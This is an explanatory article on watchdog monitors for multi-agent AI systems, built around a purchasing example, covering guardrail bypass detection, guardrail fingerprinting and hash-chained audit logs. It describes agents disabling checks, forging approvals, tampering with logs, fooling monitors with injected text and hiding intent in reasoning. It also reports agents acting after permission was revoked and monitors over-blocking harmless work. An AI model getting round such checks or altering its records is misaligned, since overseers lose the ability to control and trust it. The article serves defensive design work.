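# Watchdog monitors in multi-agent AI systems: detecting guardrail bypass and checking audit logs

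## What a watchdog is and what it watches

In a system of AI agents, a watchdog is a component separate from the agents and their safety checks. It tests whether the checks still work and whether the records of the agents' actions are still intact, and it raises an alarm when either test fails. A watchdog is needed because an agent with enough access to a company's computers can switch off a check or edit a record, as agents did in incidents in 2026.

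An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model's tool calls, keeps its memory and applies its permissions. The model produces text, and the harness turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query or a bank transfer, then returns the results so that the model can plan its next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, treats this loop of planning, acting and observing as what makes a system an agent. The report calls a system multi-agent if it contains two or more agents that can affect what the others do or know. The agents can be linked by messages, calls to a programming interface, or a folder that they both read and write.

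Systems of connected agents are rarer than the amount written about them suggests. Reid and colleagues talked to marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and concluded that most organisations have several agents but seldom connect them on purpose. The main exception is coding tools that delegate sub-tasks to worker agents. These findings come from a small selection of firms at one point in time, but much of the advice on watching many agents at once probably goes beyond what anyone has learned from doing it.

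### A purchasing system

A company might use three agents to buy its supplies. A planner agent works out what the offices need and writes purchase requests. A buyer agent picks a supplier and requests the money. A payment agent sends the money through the bank. The company's one firm rule is that any payment above 1,000 euros needs approval. It enforces this rule with a guardrail, a check that allows, blocks or holds an agent's action under a stated rule. Every request, guardrail decision and payment goes into the audit log, the ordered set of records of what the agents did, what the guardrail decided, and on whose authority.

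Suppose the planner requests eight desk chairs at 240 euros each. The total of 1,920 euros is over the limit, so the log should have four entries for the purchase: the planner's request, the buyer's request for payment, the guardrail's approval, and the payment.

A watchdog over this system has three jobs. The first is to look for signs of a guardrail bypass, which happens when an action takes effect without a valid decision from the guardrail that should have checked it, or when someone weakens or removes the guardrail itself. For example, making a payment of 1,920 euros without approval is a bypass, and so is quietly raising the limit from 1,000 euros to 10,000.

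The watchdog also re-verifies the log by rereading old records and checking that nobody has altered, deleted or reordered them. An altered record can hide a bypass. If someone changes the amount of the chair payment in the log from 1,920 euros to 920, the payment no longer appears to need an approval, and a watchdog that only matched payments against approvals would pass it.

When either check fails, the watchdog's remaining job is to alert a person or system that can respond. A warning that goes only into a file the payment agent can edit is of little use.

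Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of control from assurance activities, which check whether the controls work. A prevention control lowers the chance of a failure, a recovery control detects a failure under way and limits the damage, and a foundational control supplies things the others depend on, such as identities and logs. The company's guardrail is a prevention control, and its audit log is a foundational one. The watchdog is mostly an assurance activity and does not make the agents themselves more reliable. It is also partly a recovery control, because it can detect a failure that has already happened, such as an unapproved payment that left the bank an hour earlier.

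### Guardrails, loggers and dashboards

Three other components do work that looks similar, and a company that has all of them may believe it already has a watchdog.

The guardrail decides whether to allow an action before it happens. It has no information about payments that bypass it, so its count of wrong decisions can be zero no matter how many bypasses occur.

A logger records what it receives. If a payment agent sends it a forged approval, a logger that is working correctly stores it just as it would store a real one. A logger also doesn't, by itself, check whether earlier entries have changed since they were written.

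The tool most similar to a watchdog is the observability dashboard, which engineers use to see which agent is slow, which tool call failed and where a task went wrong. Dashboards use the trace, which records an agent's instructions, tool calls, memory operations, messages and outputs during a run. Engineers have no reason to suspect that the trace is false when they are debugging, and if someone has edited the log, the dashboard shows the edited version.

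Most research on traces has also assumed honest records. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on how to record and connect the steps of an agent's run and found, among other gaps, that few reported tamper-evident traces. A log is tamper-evident when a reader can detect a later change to it, whether or not anything prevents the change. The reviewers chose the works by following citations outward from fifteen starting works, without an independent second coder. Because the review covers papers and standards, it is weak evidence about what commercial products do. Still, the scarcity of tamper-evident traces is what one would expect if the tools were designed with bugs in mind.

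### The watchdog timer and the reference monitor

The name is much older than language models. A watchdog timer is a counter, often on its own chip, that runs down towards zero. A working computer restarts the counter at regular intervals, typically between ten milliseconds and a minute. Engineers call this kicking the watchdog. If the computer hangs, the counter runs out, and the timer resets the machine or forces its outputs into a safe state. Space probes carry such timers because nobody can reach them to restart them by hand.

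Agent systems use the same idea in the form of a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is running. A missing heartbeat raises an alarm, but as with a watchdog timer, a program can keep sending the signal when it is badly broken. On a Linux machine, a background program may kick the timer on schedule without testing anything, so the timer catches little besides a total crash. Better designs send the kick only after a set of self-tests has passed. Some timers accept a kick only within a set window, so a runaway loop that kicks constantly also counts as a fault. These refinements work well against accidental faults, but much less well against a program that misbehaves while still sending the correct signal.

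The United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) warned that a hostile user could modify the operating system to "by-pass or suspend security controls". Commercial systems of the time offered little defence because their designers had built the controls on the assumption that any violation would be accidental.

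The answer that came out of this work was the reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between every user or program and every piece of data, and rules on each attempt at access. It has to meet three requirements:

- The system invokes it on every access, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to verify that it is correct.

The mechanism has to be small because someone must be able to examine all of it to know that it is right. The alternative Anderson considered was to hire skilled attackers and see whether they got in. They always had, but even if a team had failed, the study argued, the security of the system would still have been unknown, because attackers who find no hole prove very little.

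In the purchasing system, the reference monitor is a standard for the guardrail. Every payment over 1,000 euros should pass through the guardrail, and no agent should be able to change it. The watchdog checks from outside whether the guardrail still meets this standard. The watchdog is also a security mechanism, so it too should be tamper-resistant and small. In an afternoon, a competent person can check a short program that compares two lists, but not a large language model with a long prompt.

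Anderson held that security has little chance unless designers put it in from the start, but a watchdog is very often added to a system that already exists. A watchdog added to a badly designed payment system can usefully report that money left without approval, but it doesn't fix the design.

### What "independent" can mean

In May 2026, Singapore convened scientists, AI developers and government institutes to agree on priorities in AI safety. The resulting principles for agents require monitoring to run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. They don't specify whether the developer, the cloud platform or a third party supplies the monitoring. They also don't specify what has to be separate from what, and there are at least five possibilities.

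| What is separate | In the purchasing system | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The watchdog runs as its own program, preferably on another machine | The crash that stops the payment agent also stops the watchdog |
| Credentials | No agent holds an account that can change the watchdog's settings | An agent with administrator rights switches the watchdog off |
| Storage | The watchdog keeps its own copy of what it last saw in the log | Whoever rewrites the log also rewrites the copy used for comparison |
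| Model | Any language model in the watchdog differs from the one behind the agents | Both models misread the same forged invoice in the same way |
| Operator | The internal auditors run it, and the purchasing team does not | The manager whose agents misbehaved mutes the alarm |

A watchdog can have some of these forms of separation without the others. A separate process is the easiest to arrange but the least valuable on its own, because if two programs run under the same administrator account, anyone with that account can remove the separation. Separate credentials and separate storage provide most of the protection against tampering by an agent.

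A separate model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), cited by Reid and colleagues, reports a test of more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model, even one from another company, is therefore a poor check on the cases where the first one fails. But much of a watchdog's work needs no model. Ordinary code can match payments to approvals without sharing a language model's misreadings, though it can have bugs of its own.

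The case for a separate operator comes from ordinary accounting practice. Organisations have long separated duties so that no one person can both start and approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues count this among the existing practices that companies can extend to agents.

### What several agents add

A watchdog is useful even for a single agent with a guardrail and a log, but its job is harder with several agents, largely because they delegate to each other. When the buyer agent asks the payment agent for 1,920 euros, the payment agent has to judge whether the request is legitimate, and language models are not generally trained to question the authority behind an instruction. Security engineers call it a confused deputy failure when an agent without a permission gets an agent that has it to act on its behalf. Many systems check authority only once, at the start of a task, but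 Reid and colleagues recommend checking it again at every privileged action. The watchdog should therefore never treat a request from one agent to another as evidence of approval. It has to trace the payment back to a decision by the guardrail.

Delegation also creates agents that nobody is tracking. If the buyer starts a helper agent to compare prices, and the company then shuts the buyer down, the helper may keep running. A watchdog that has only a list of the three agents the company set up will not detect the helper.

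Putting a checking agent inside the chain doesn't help much either. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studied a pipeline of a planner, an executor and a critic. Reid and colleagues report that it found a flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and that the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

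A watchdog also watches the infrastructure that the agents share. In mid-2025 the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit project AI Digest, had four agents organise an event. OpenAI's o3 made up a contact list of 93 people and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name in the shared folder, and agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them that it did not exist. These models are old by now and nobody was attacking the system, but the false belief spread through a file, without any further message, even though the agents came from different companies. In the purchasing system, a file called "approved suppliers" could mislead the agents in the same way.

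The records are also split across several logs. The planner's request may sit in one log, the guardrail's approval in another, and the payment in a third that belongs to the software connecting to the bank, so no single log covers the whole chair purchase. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may then fail to say which agent caused an outcome: entries are missing, the decisive step is hard to pick out from a complete set of entries, or the harm came from several actions that were each reasonable and there was no decisive step. Better records help only with the first two. Reid and colleagues want the log to cover every agent's actions, handoffs, changes of state and intermediate outputs. They also want an identifier for each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the same buyer otherwise look identical in the log.

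Under auditability, the principles from the Singapore meeting require that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Agent developers are to build logging that captures inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning. Deployers, the organisations that use the agents, are to protect the log, make it tamper-evident and set up alerts on it. Where there are several agents, keeping the trail coherent is the responsibility of whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to the agents and passes work between them.

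In the purchasing company, the purchasing team or its own IT staff is probably responsible for the records. This is sensible because nobody else sees every handoff. But these people are also the best placed to change the records, which is a strong reason to have the watchdog report to someone else.

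## What counts as a guardrail bypass and how it is detected

A "guardrail bypass" alarm could refer to four different events: the guardrail stopped an attempt, an action went ahead without reaching the guardrail, the guardrail checked an action and wrongly allowed it, or someone weakened the guardrail or switched it off. Each leaves a different trace, so a watchdog that checks only one place will miss some of them.

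| Event | In the purchasing system | In the guardrail's log | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked attempt | The payment agent tries to pay 1,920 euros without approval, and the guardrail refuses | A refusal | No payment |
| Skipped check | The payment agent pays through a second bank connection that nobody put behind the guardrail | Nothing | 1,920 euros paid |
| Wrong approval | The guardrail accepts the planner's remark that the manager is fine with it as the manager's consent | An approval | 1,920 euros paid |
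| Weakened guardrail | Someone has raised the limit to 10,000 euros | A note that the payment is under the limit | 1,920 euros paid |

### What each event leaves behind

A blocked attempt is not a bypass, because the guardrail worked. The watchdog should still count it, since an agent that keeps trying may eventually find a way around the guardrail. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents against such limits. In one run, the gate refused a forbidden operation seven times. These attempts appear in the gate's log but not in the log of the service behind it, so a watchdog reading only the service's log would have missed them. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, few enough for a person to review each one.

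A guardrail can block an action without having judged whether it is permitted. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on the same operation with different evidence of permission, so that half of the requests were lawful and half forbidden. One guardrail was a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, which had to write its findings in a set format. In one run it stopped all 80 forbidden actions, but it had correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 were stopped because the software could not read the model's output, and the system stops any action without a readable decision. The same fault also stopped permitted actions, and only 10 of 80 went through. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, the model still let no forbidden action through, and 71 permitted ones succeeded. A guardrail's log should therefore record refusals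 and failures separately, so that the watchdog can detect when a guardrail is broken.

A skipped check leaves nothing in the guardrail's log, so the watchdog has to start from the effect, in this case the payment at the bank, and look for the decision that should go with it. It also needs a list of actions that don't require a decision. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a language model approves or blocks risky commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits inside the project bypass that model by design. Without this list, a watchdog would raise an alarm at nearly every step.

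A wrong approval is strictly an error rather than a bypass, because the guardrail did judge the action. It is the hardest of the four to find from records, since the approval and the payment match. To detect it, the watchdog has to judge the request again, and it can also make mistakes. Some guardrails often make this error. Of the eight that Jing and colleagues tested, two judged all 160 requests correctly, while Qwen3Guard allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Qwen3Guard is a model for screening harmful content, and an unauthorised refund contains nothing toxic.

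When someone weakens the guardrail, every payment can have a matching decision and every decision can follow the rules in force, so the evidence is in the rules themselves. This can happen without an attack, and tired users probably weaken more guardrails than agents do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. About half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

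### Matching every payment to an approval

The simplest test for a skipped check is a rule that every effect needs a matching, unexpired approval. In the purchasing system the watchdog would:

1. take each payment above 1,000 euros from the bank's own record, because the agents' log may leave one out;
2. look for an approval of this exact payment, with the same amount, recipient and purchase;
3. check that the approval came from the guardrail and that no agent forged it;
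4. check that the approval was still in force when the money left;
5. mark the approval as used, so that it cannot cover another payment.

Real products have failed to tie approvals to the exact action and the exact time. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, studied seventeen published security flaws, all since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, an approval existed but did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval still applied after a change that should have cancelled it, such as a rewritten script.

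Santos-Grueiro's remedy is to check authority at the moment an action becomes permanent. One approval has to meet five conditions:

- The grant is live: nobody has withdrawn the approval for the chairs.
- Its premises are current: the supplier's bank account is still the one the approver looked at.
- Its dependencies are complete: if the approval was subject to a price check, the price check has finished.
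- It is specific to the action: it names 1,920 euros and this supplier.
- The path is eligible: nobody has cancelled the task on which the payment agent is working.

A single approval *J* must satisfy every condition (∃*J* ∀condition). A weaker check requires only that each condition hold for some approval, possibly a different one for each (∀condition ∃*J*), so it can pass a payment that nobody approved.

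Suppose the manager approves a payment to the chair supplier's bank account, and the supplier then changes its account. The manager approves a payment to the new account, then withdraws that approval but forgets about the older one. Using only genuine records, the weaker check finds an approval in force (the old one) and an approval that names the current account (the withdrawn one), so it lets 1,920 euros go to the new account.

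In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the stricter check ran before the action and could block it. On coding tasks, three models tried to publish to a production system after their permission was revoked without notice. A system that only checked whether the code had changed carried out all twelve attempts, while the system with the stricter check carried out none. The models were not trying to cheat. In a related test, three of the five models nearly always held back when they received timely notice of the change, but all five mostly went ahead without it.

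A watchdog can run the same check afterwards, but it must determine whether the approval was valid when the payment went out, which may differ from its current status. It therefore needs a dated history of approvals, withdrawn approvals and supplier details.

It also needs records that connect a payment to its approval. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) says a reviewer should be able to reconstruct the full chain for every decision: request, certificate, policy, manifest, tool call, decision and outcome. The certificate is a record of what the user asked for that software can check. In *Before the Tool Call* (2026), the guardrail signs a record of each decision, including refusals, and refuses whenever an agent's credentials have expired or the policy is unavailable. *aiAuthZ* (2026) keeps the policy and the keys on a separate host that the agents cannot access, so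 an agent controlled by an attacker cannot forge an approval.

Delegation needs its own rule. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes that if an action needs approval at any point on a chain of calls, the whole chain needs it. The buyer then can't get around the limit by handing the job to the payment agent.

Matching catches only what a rule states. If the planner orders four chairs on Monday and four on Tuesday, the company makes two payments of 960 euros. Neither needs approval, so the watchdog finds no match, and the company spends 1,920 euros on chairs without anyone approving it. The rule covers individual payments, but the company presumably cared about whole purchases. It could add a rule that totals the payments to each supplier over a week, but a planner that waited eight days between orders would still pass. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee has the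 same gap because it excludes any fact that the policy leaves out.

### Comparing the guardrail with an approved fingerprint

Matching also fails to detect a raised limit. If someone changes 1,000 to 10,000 in the guardrail's settings and the watchdog reads the limit from the same place, the chair payment no longer seems to need an approval.

The watchdog can detect the change with a fingerprint, a short string that a hash function computes from the guardrail's code and settings. Changing even one digit in the settings produces a different string. The company reviews the guardrail, computes the fingerprint of the approved version, and stores it where no agent can write. The watchdog periodically computes the fingerprint of the guardrail in use and compares the two. If they differ and nobody has approved a change, it raises an alarm. The fingerprint should cover everything that affects a decision,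 including exemptions and users' own allow rules. Otherwise, it would leave out the settings that Claude Code's users loosened.

It is harder than it sounds to fingerprint the guardrail that is actually in use. The settings file can be correct while the running program uses other values that it loaded earlier, and an altered guardrail could simply report the old fingerprint. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, dealt with this by running the guardrail in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. The method has four steps:

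1. When the guardrail loads, the environment computes its fingerprint.
2. For each response, the environment signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and a hash of the input and output.
3. A verifier computes the expected fingerprint from the guardrail's public code.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares both the fingerprint and the hash with the expected values.

The researchers altered a line of the guardrail's code in each of ten trials, and the comparison detected the change every time. Guardrail checks and responses took 25% to 38% longer, and the server cost about 18 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent without this protection.

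A matching fingerprint proves that the approved guardrail ran, but the guardrail may still misclassify content. In the same experiments, Llama Guard 3, a model that screens text for safety, caught only 54% of unsafe content. The fingerprint also covers only the program it measures. Jin and colleagues reached Llama Guard through another company's online service, so the fingerprint covered the instructions for calling the model but not the model itself.

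A watchdog that compares fingerprints only at startup will miss a limit that someone raises that afternoon. Even hourly checks, run on the hour, will miss a limit raised at 2:10 and restored at 2:50. The company can close this gap by having the guardrail write the fingerprint of its current policy into every decision record. The record of a payment made under the 10,000-euro limit will then show the wrong fingerprint even after someone restores the original limit. This works as long as the guardrail records correctly which policy it used, which the trusted environment helps ensure.

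Most mismatches will probably come from legitimate updates, and a fingerprint doesn't show whether an update made the guardrail better or worse. Jing and colleagues added a second reviewer to a model that had made one wrong approval in 1,215 requests. The reviewer removed that error but rejected 171 lawful requests. Before the company approves a new fingerprint, it can run a fixed set of permitted and forbidden requests through the old and new versions and compare the decisions one by one. Comparing totals isn't enough, because an update can allow some lawful requests that the old version blocked while blocking others that it allowed.

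### When every step is permitted

When several agents work together, a rule can be broken even though no single step looks wrong. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes the general fault, in which each component enforces its own rules correctly but a restriction gets lost between them.

Suppose the company has a second rule that employees' health information must not leave the company. The planner is allowed to read workplace assessments to see who needs a special chair, and to send requests to the buyer. It sends a request for an orthopaedic chair and adds that the employee, Maria, has a slipped disc. The buyer, which is allowed to email suppliers, pastes the whole request into an email asking for a quote. Both agents stayed within their permissions, but a supplier now has Maria's diagnosis. *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system for authorising tool calls, blocks a similar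 pattern, in which an agent reads sensitive data and then makes an unauthorised network connection, even if it would permit each step alone.

To detect the leak, a watchdog has to follow the diagnosis from one agent to the next. Matching payments with approvals would miss it because no money has moved, and checking the guardrail's fingerprint would miss it because nobody has changed the guardrail.

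One way to do this is to compile the written policy into rules that software can check over a whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of messages and actions in a run. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, built a guard of this kind for multi-agent systems. Before the run, a language model translates the policy into predicates, which are statements that can be true or false, and rules that combine them. The health rule needs two predicates:

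- *p* = this message contains health information
- *q* = this message goes outside the company

The rule is then ¬(*p* ∧ *q*), meaning that both must not be true at once. During the run, four components apply the rules to every message and action:

- The state tracker keeps the list of predicates that are currently true. To save time, it updates only the ones most relevant to the current message, plus any that the rules for the current tool require.
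- The policy verifier tests the rules against this list and names the facts behind any violation.
- The threat watcher keeps a risk score for each agent. The new score is *α* times the old score plus (1 − *α*) times the risk of the latest message, so past suspicion fades gradually.
- The referee allows or blocks the message. A small model rules first, and only refusals and unclear cases go to a larger one.

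When the planner sends its request to the buyer, *p* is true but *q* is false, so the rule holds. When the buyer emails the supplier, both are true, so the referee should block the email. This depends on a language model recognising the health information. It would probably recognise "slipped disc", but it might miss "something with more support than last time, now that Maria is back".

Yang and colleagues tested QuadSentinel on AgentHarm, a set of 176 harmful tasks with harmless variants, using GPT-4o models for both the agents and the guard. It blocked 85.2% of the harmful tasks and wrongly blocked 2.3% of the harmless ones. The researchers also evaluated by hand a subset of ST-WebAgentBench, a set of office tasks in a web browser. On that subset, QuadSentinel was right in 93.6% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 3.4%.

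The referee's design made a large difference. With a single referee instead of the two-step one, the guard caught every harmful task in AgentHarm but also blocked 34.1% of the harmless ones. With Qwen3 models, also without the two-step referee, it caught 88.6% of harmful tasks and blocked 15.9% of harmless ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so the trade-off between misses and false alarms is more informative than the exact rates.

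AgentHarm tests whether a guard recognises harmful tasks, but not whether an agent can get round the guard. Yang and colleagues assume that no attacker can alter the guard's settings or compiled rules. They suggest signing these when they are built and verifying the signature at startup, which has the timing problem described above. They also acknowledge that an attacker might mislead the language models inside the guard, and that a bad translation of the policy would produce the wrong rules. A person can review the compiled rules before the run, and probably should, since the guard would otherwise enforce any mistranslation.

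Another approach is to treat the run as a graph. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents each agent and tool as a node, and each message or tool call as an edge. Its monitor first maps the connections that the system allows. A language model then proposes ways someone could abuse them, and security experts revise the list into a library of attack paths.

During the run, the monitor checks individual nodes for problems such as an agent acting outside its role, and individual edges for problems such as a message with malicious instructions. It also compares whole paths with the library. If a path matches, the monitor rechecks its nodes and edges with a stricter threshold, and if it still finds nothing abnormal, it passes the case to a person. This would suit Maria's diagnosis, because the path from the assessment file through the planner and buyer to an outside email is suspicious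 even though each step is normal.

The evidence for SentinelAgent is thin. It detected the researchers' staged attacks on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose multi-agent system, but the paper reports neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The paper also assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor.

In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same paths as ordinary replies, so the monitor had to check the content to tell them apart. The purchasing system has the same problem, because every legitimate order for a special chair takes the same path as the leaked diagnosis.

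It can even be hard to tell which edges belong in the graph. Wang and colleagues note that a flat log may show an agent retrieving a web page and later sending an email without showing whether the page supplied the email's content. More detailed logging doesn't establish that the email depended on the page. Someone has to replay the run without the page or track the data as it moves between steps.

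The company could instead prevent the leak by narrowing permissions. Under the rules in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, a chain of agents may use only the tools that every agent in the chain may use. The planner may not email outsiders, so a buyer acting on the planner's request may not either. This would keep the diagnosis inside the company but also stop the buyer from asking any supplier for a quote on the planner's behalf. To get those quotes, the company would have to either give the planner permission to email suppliers, which it had good reason to withhold, or rely on detection.

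### Models that read actions and reasoning

A watchdog can also leave the whole judgement to a language model. This is attractive when a precise rule would be hard to write, such as a rule against spending more than the manager would want.

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, combines models of this kind with signed records. The operator first writes an intent specification listing the agent's goals, forbidden actions, policies and the conditions for extra checks. Every tool call passes through a layer that signs a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, and hashes of the input and result. Small audit agents read the receipts while the main agent works. They apply fixed rules, a statistical classifier trained on good and bad behaviour, and a comparison of the main agent's explanations with its goals. If the combined score falls below a threshold, the system can require the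 main agent to explain itself, and a controller can pause it or cut off its tools.

Gupta ran 150 test episodes with small models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the audit agents took 11.9 seconds to detect a violation, compared with 21.8 seconds for a simpler log monitor. Gupta gives no detection rate, so it is unclear how many violations went undetected.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The text reports a false alarm rate under 7% and a time to fix problems of about 6 seconds, but the results table lists 9% and 9.2 seconds. The text also reports a 12.4% cut in detection time, but going from 21.8 to 11.9 seconds is a cut of about 45%. The design is reasonable, but these results are weak evidence that it works. They also can't show how well the audit agents, which are deliberately simpler than the agents they watch, would monitor a much more capable model.

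Anthropic's figures for auto mode are more informative because they include real traffic. The check has two stages, a quick filter and a slower review of whatever the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The full check blocked 0.4%, which can still mean several harmless actions blocked each day when agents take thousands.

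The slower review also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% for the filter alone to 17% for the full check. With so few cases, the full check's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but accepted consent that did not cover the action. In the purchasing system, this would be like treating a manager's "please sort out the chairs" as approval to spend 1,920 euros.

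People may well do worse. In a later test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands, one of which the researchers had replaced with a clearly dangerous one. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and those who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught it only about 5% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. That figure probably overstates how well the check works, because Anthropic was testing its own product and a clearly dangerous command is easier to judge than one from an agent that is being too helpful. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, supplied harder synthetic attacks, and the check's miss rate on these fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

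The model in auto mode reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the model to approve an action, and it keeps out malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. However, the model often can't determine where a value came from. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

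When one agent delegates to a helper, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so whatever the helper does appears to have the user's authority. Anthropic therefore checks a task when the agent hands it over, while the task is still recognisable as the agent's own choice. It checks again when the results come back, reading the helper's full history of actions, because something the helper read may have hijacked it.

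Other monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. They can expose a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless, and they complement action monitors, which can catch a harmful action that comes with innocent reasoning. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports, largely from adversarial tests, that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore less reassuring than it used to be. The same caution applies to the explanations that Gupta's system requires from a suspect agent.

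Text can also mislead the monitor. If a supplier's invoice contains the words "already approved by finance", a watchdog that reads the invoice may accept the claim just as the buying agent did, especially if similar models run both. A model's verdict should therefore be able to add an alarm but not cancel one raised by a direct comparison of records. If the bank has sent 1,920 euros and no approval exists, the alarm should stand even if the model judges the purchase reasonable.

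## How an audit log is made tamper-evident

A watchdog can reliably match payments to approvals only if nobody has altered the log. The log therefore needs records that are detailed enough to check and stored in a way that exposes later changes.

### What one record should hold

Many agent logs list only the model's prompts and tool calls. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that critical failures happen when the harness moves information from one place to another. They call these moves state transfers and count eight kinds. For example, a web page enters the model's prompt, the harness summarizes a long history, or one agent delegates a task to another. If the summary drops a user's instruction, a log of tool calls won't show it.

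Shah and Kathrotia want a record of every transfer. The harness should write it, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, and the record should go into a store that no agent can change. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose a similar record that also names the version of the policy in force. Combining the two, the record of the chair payment might look like this:

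| Field | Content | Use to a watchdog |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Record 4, the time, the fingerprint of record 3 | Detecting missing or reordered records |
| Agent | Payment agent, session 31 | Knowing which agent acted |
| Delegated task | "Pay for eight chairs", with a pointer to the buyer's own record | Tracing the payment to its origin |
| Inputs | Fingerprints of the buyer's request and the invoice, each with its source and a trust label | Finding what influenced the payment |
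| Guardrail decision | Allowed under approval 57, used once so far | Detecting a second use of one approval |
| Policy version | The version with the 1,000-euro limit | Detecting a raised limit |
| Result | 1,920 euros sent, with the bank's reference | Comparing the log with the bank's record |

The count of uses matters because an agent that retries after a crash can carry out one approval twice.

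Under the principles from the Singapore meeting, an audit log should include traces of the agent's reasoning. But Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the reasoning out because it varies between models, it raises privacy problems, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it.

One missing field can make a rule impossible to check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore allows three outcomes when checking a log against a rule: the system complied, it broke the rule, or there isn't enough information in the log to tell. If the log has no field for approvals, the company can't check its 1,000-euro rule, however many records it has. Such gaps are common. Shah and Kathrotia describe an earlier study that ran a monitor over existing agent logs, which rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. The monitor caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3%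 of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their own format on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault. Their checks caught 16.7% of the faults with a log of tool calls alone and 98.3% with the full records, with no false alarms in either case. They planted the kinds of faults that their records were meant to expose, so the checks would probably catch a smaller share in a real system. The more useful result is that removing the fields that link each output to its inputs cut the share of faulty runs in which they could name the exact step at fault from 98.3% to 48.3%.

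Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the guardrail's decision on one destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right record.

### The ordinary file

The simplest log is a text file to which the harness adds a line for each event. A reader cannot tell from the file whether it has been changed, and in many agent products the agent's own tools can write to it.

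Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and similar assistants, which run on a user's own computer and accept add-ons from strangers. Most of them kept a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool could overwrite. The researchers then attacked four popular assistants with recommended settings, and managed to tamper with the log on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw but not on Nanobot. The attacker only had to be able to send the assistant messages and didn't need access to the computer. IronClaw's developers had made security a main goal, and NemoClaw runs its agent inside a sandbox, so working on security in general evidently doesn't guarantee a protected log.

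Operating systems have long protected their logs better. Linux, for example, can mark a file as append-only, so that programs can add lines but can't change old ones. This would stop most agents from altering past entries. However, an administrator can remove the mark, edit the file and put the mark back, and the file itself will show no sign of the edit.

### The hash chain

A hash chain makes the file itself carry evidence of a change. Each record gets a fingerprint computed from its own content and the fingerprint before it:

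h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is record number *i*, h_i is its fingerprint, H is a hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a log that uses the word "GENESIS" for this value. To check the log, a program recomputes every fingerprint from the beginning and reports the first one that differs from the stored value.

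The software has to turn a record into the same bytes every time. JSON, the usual format for agent logs, allows the same fields in any order, so saving the file again could break the chain and cause a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a binary format that allows only one way of writing each record.

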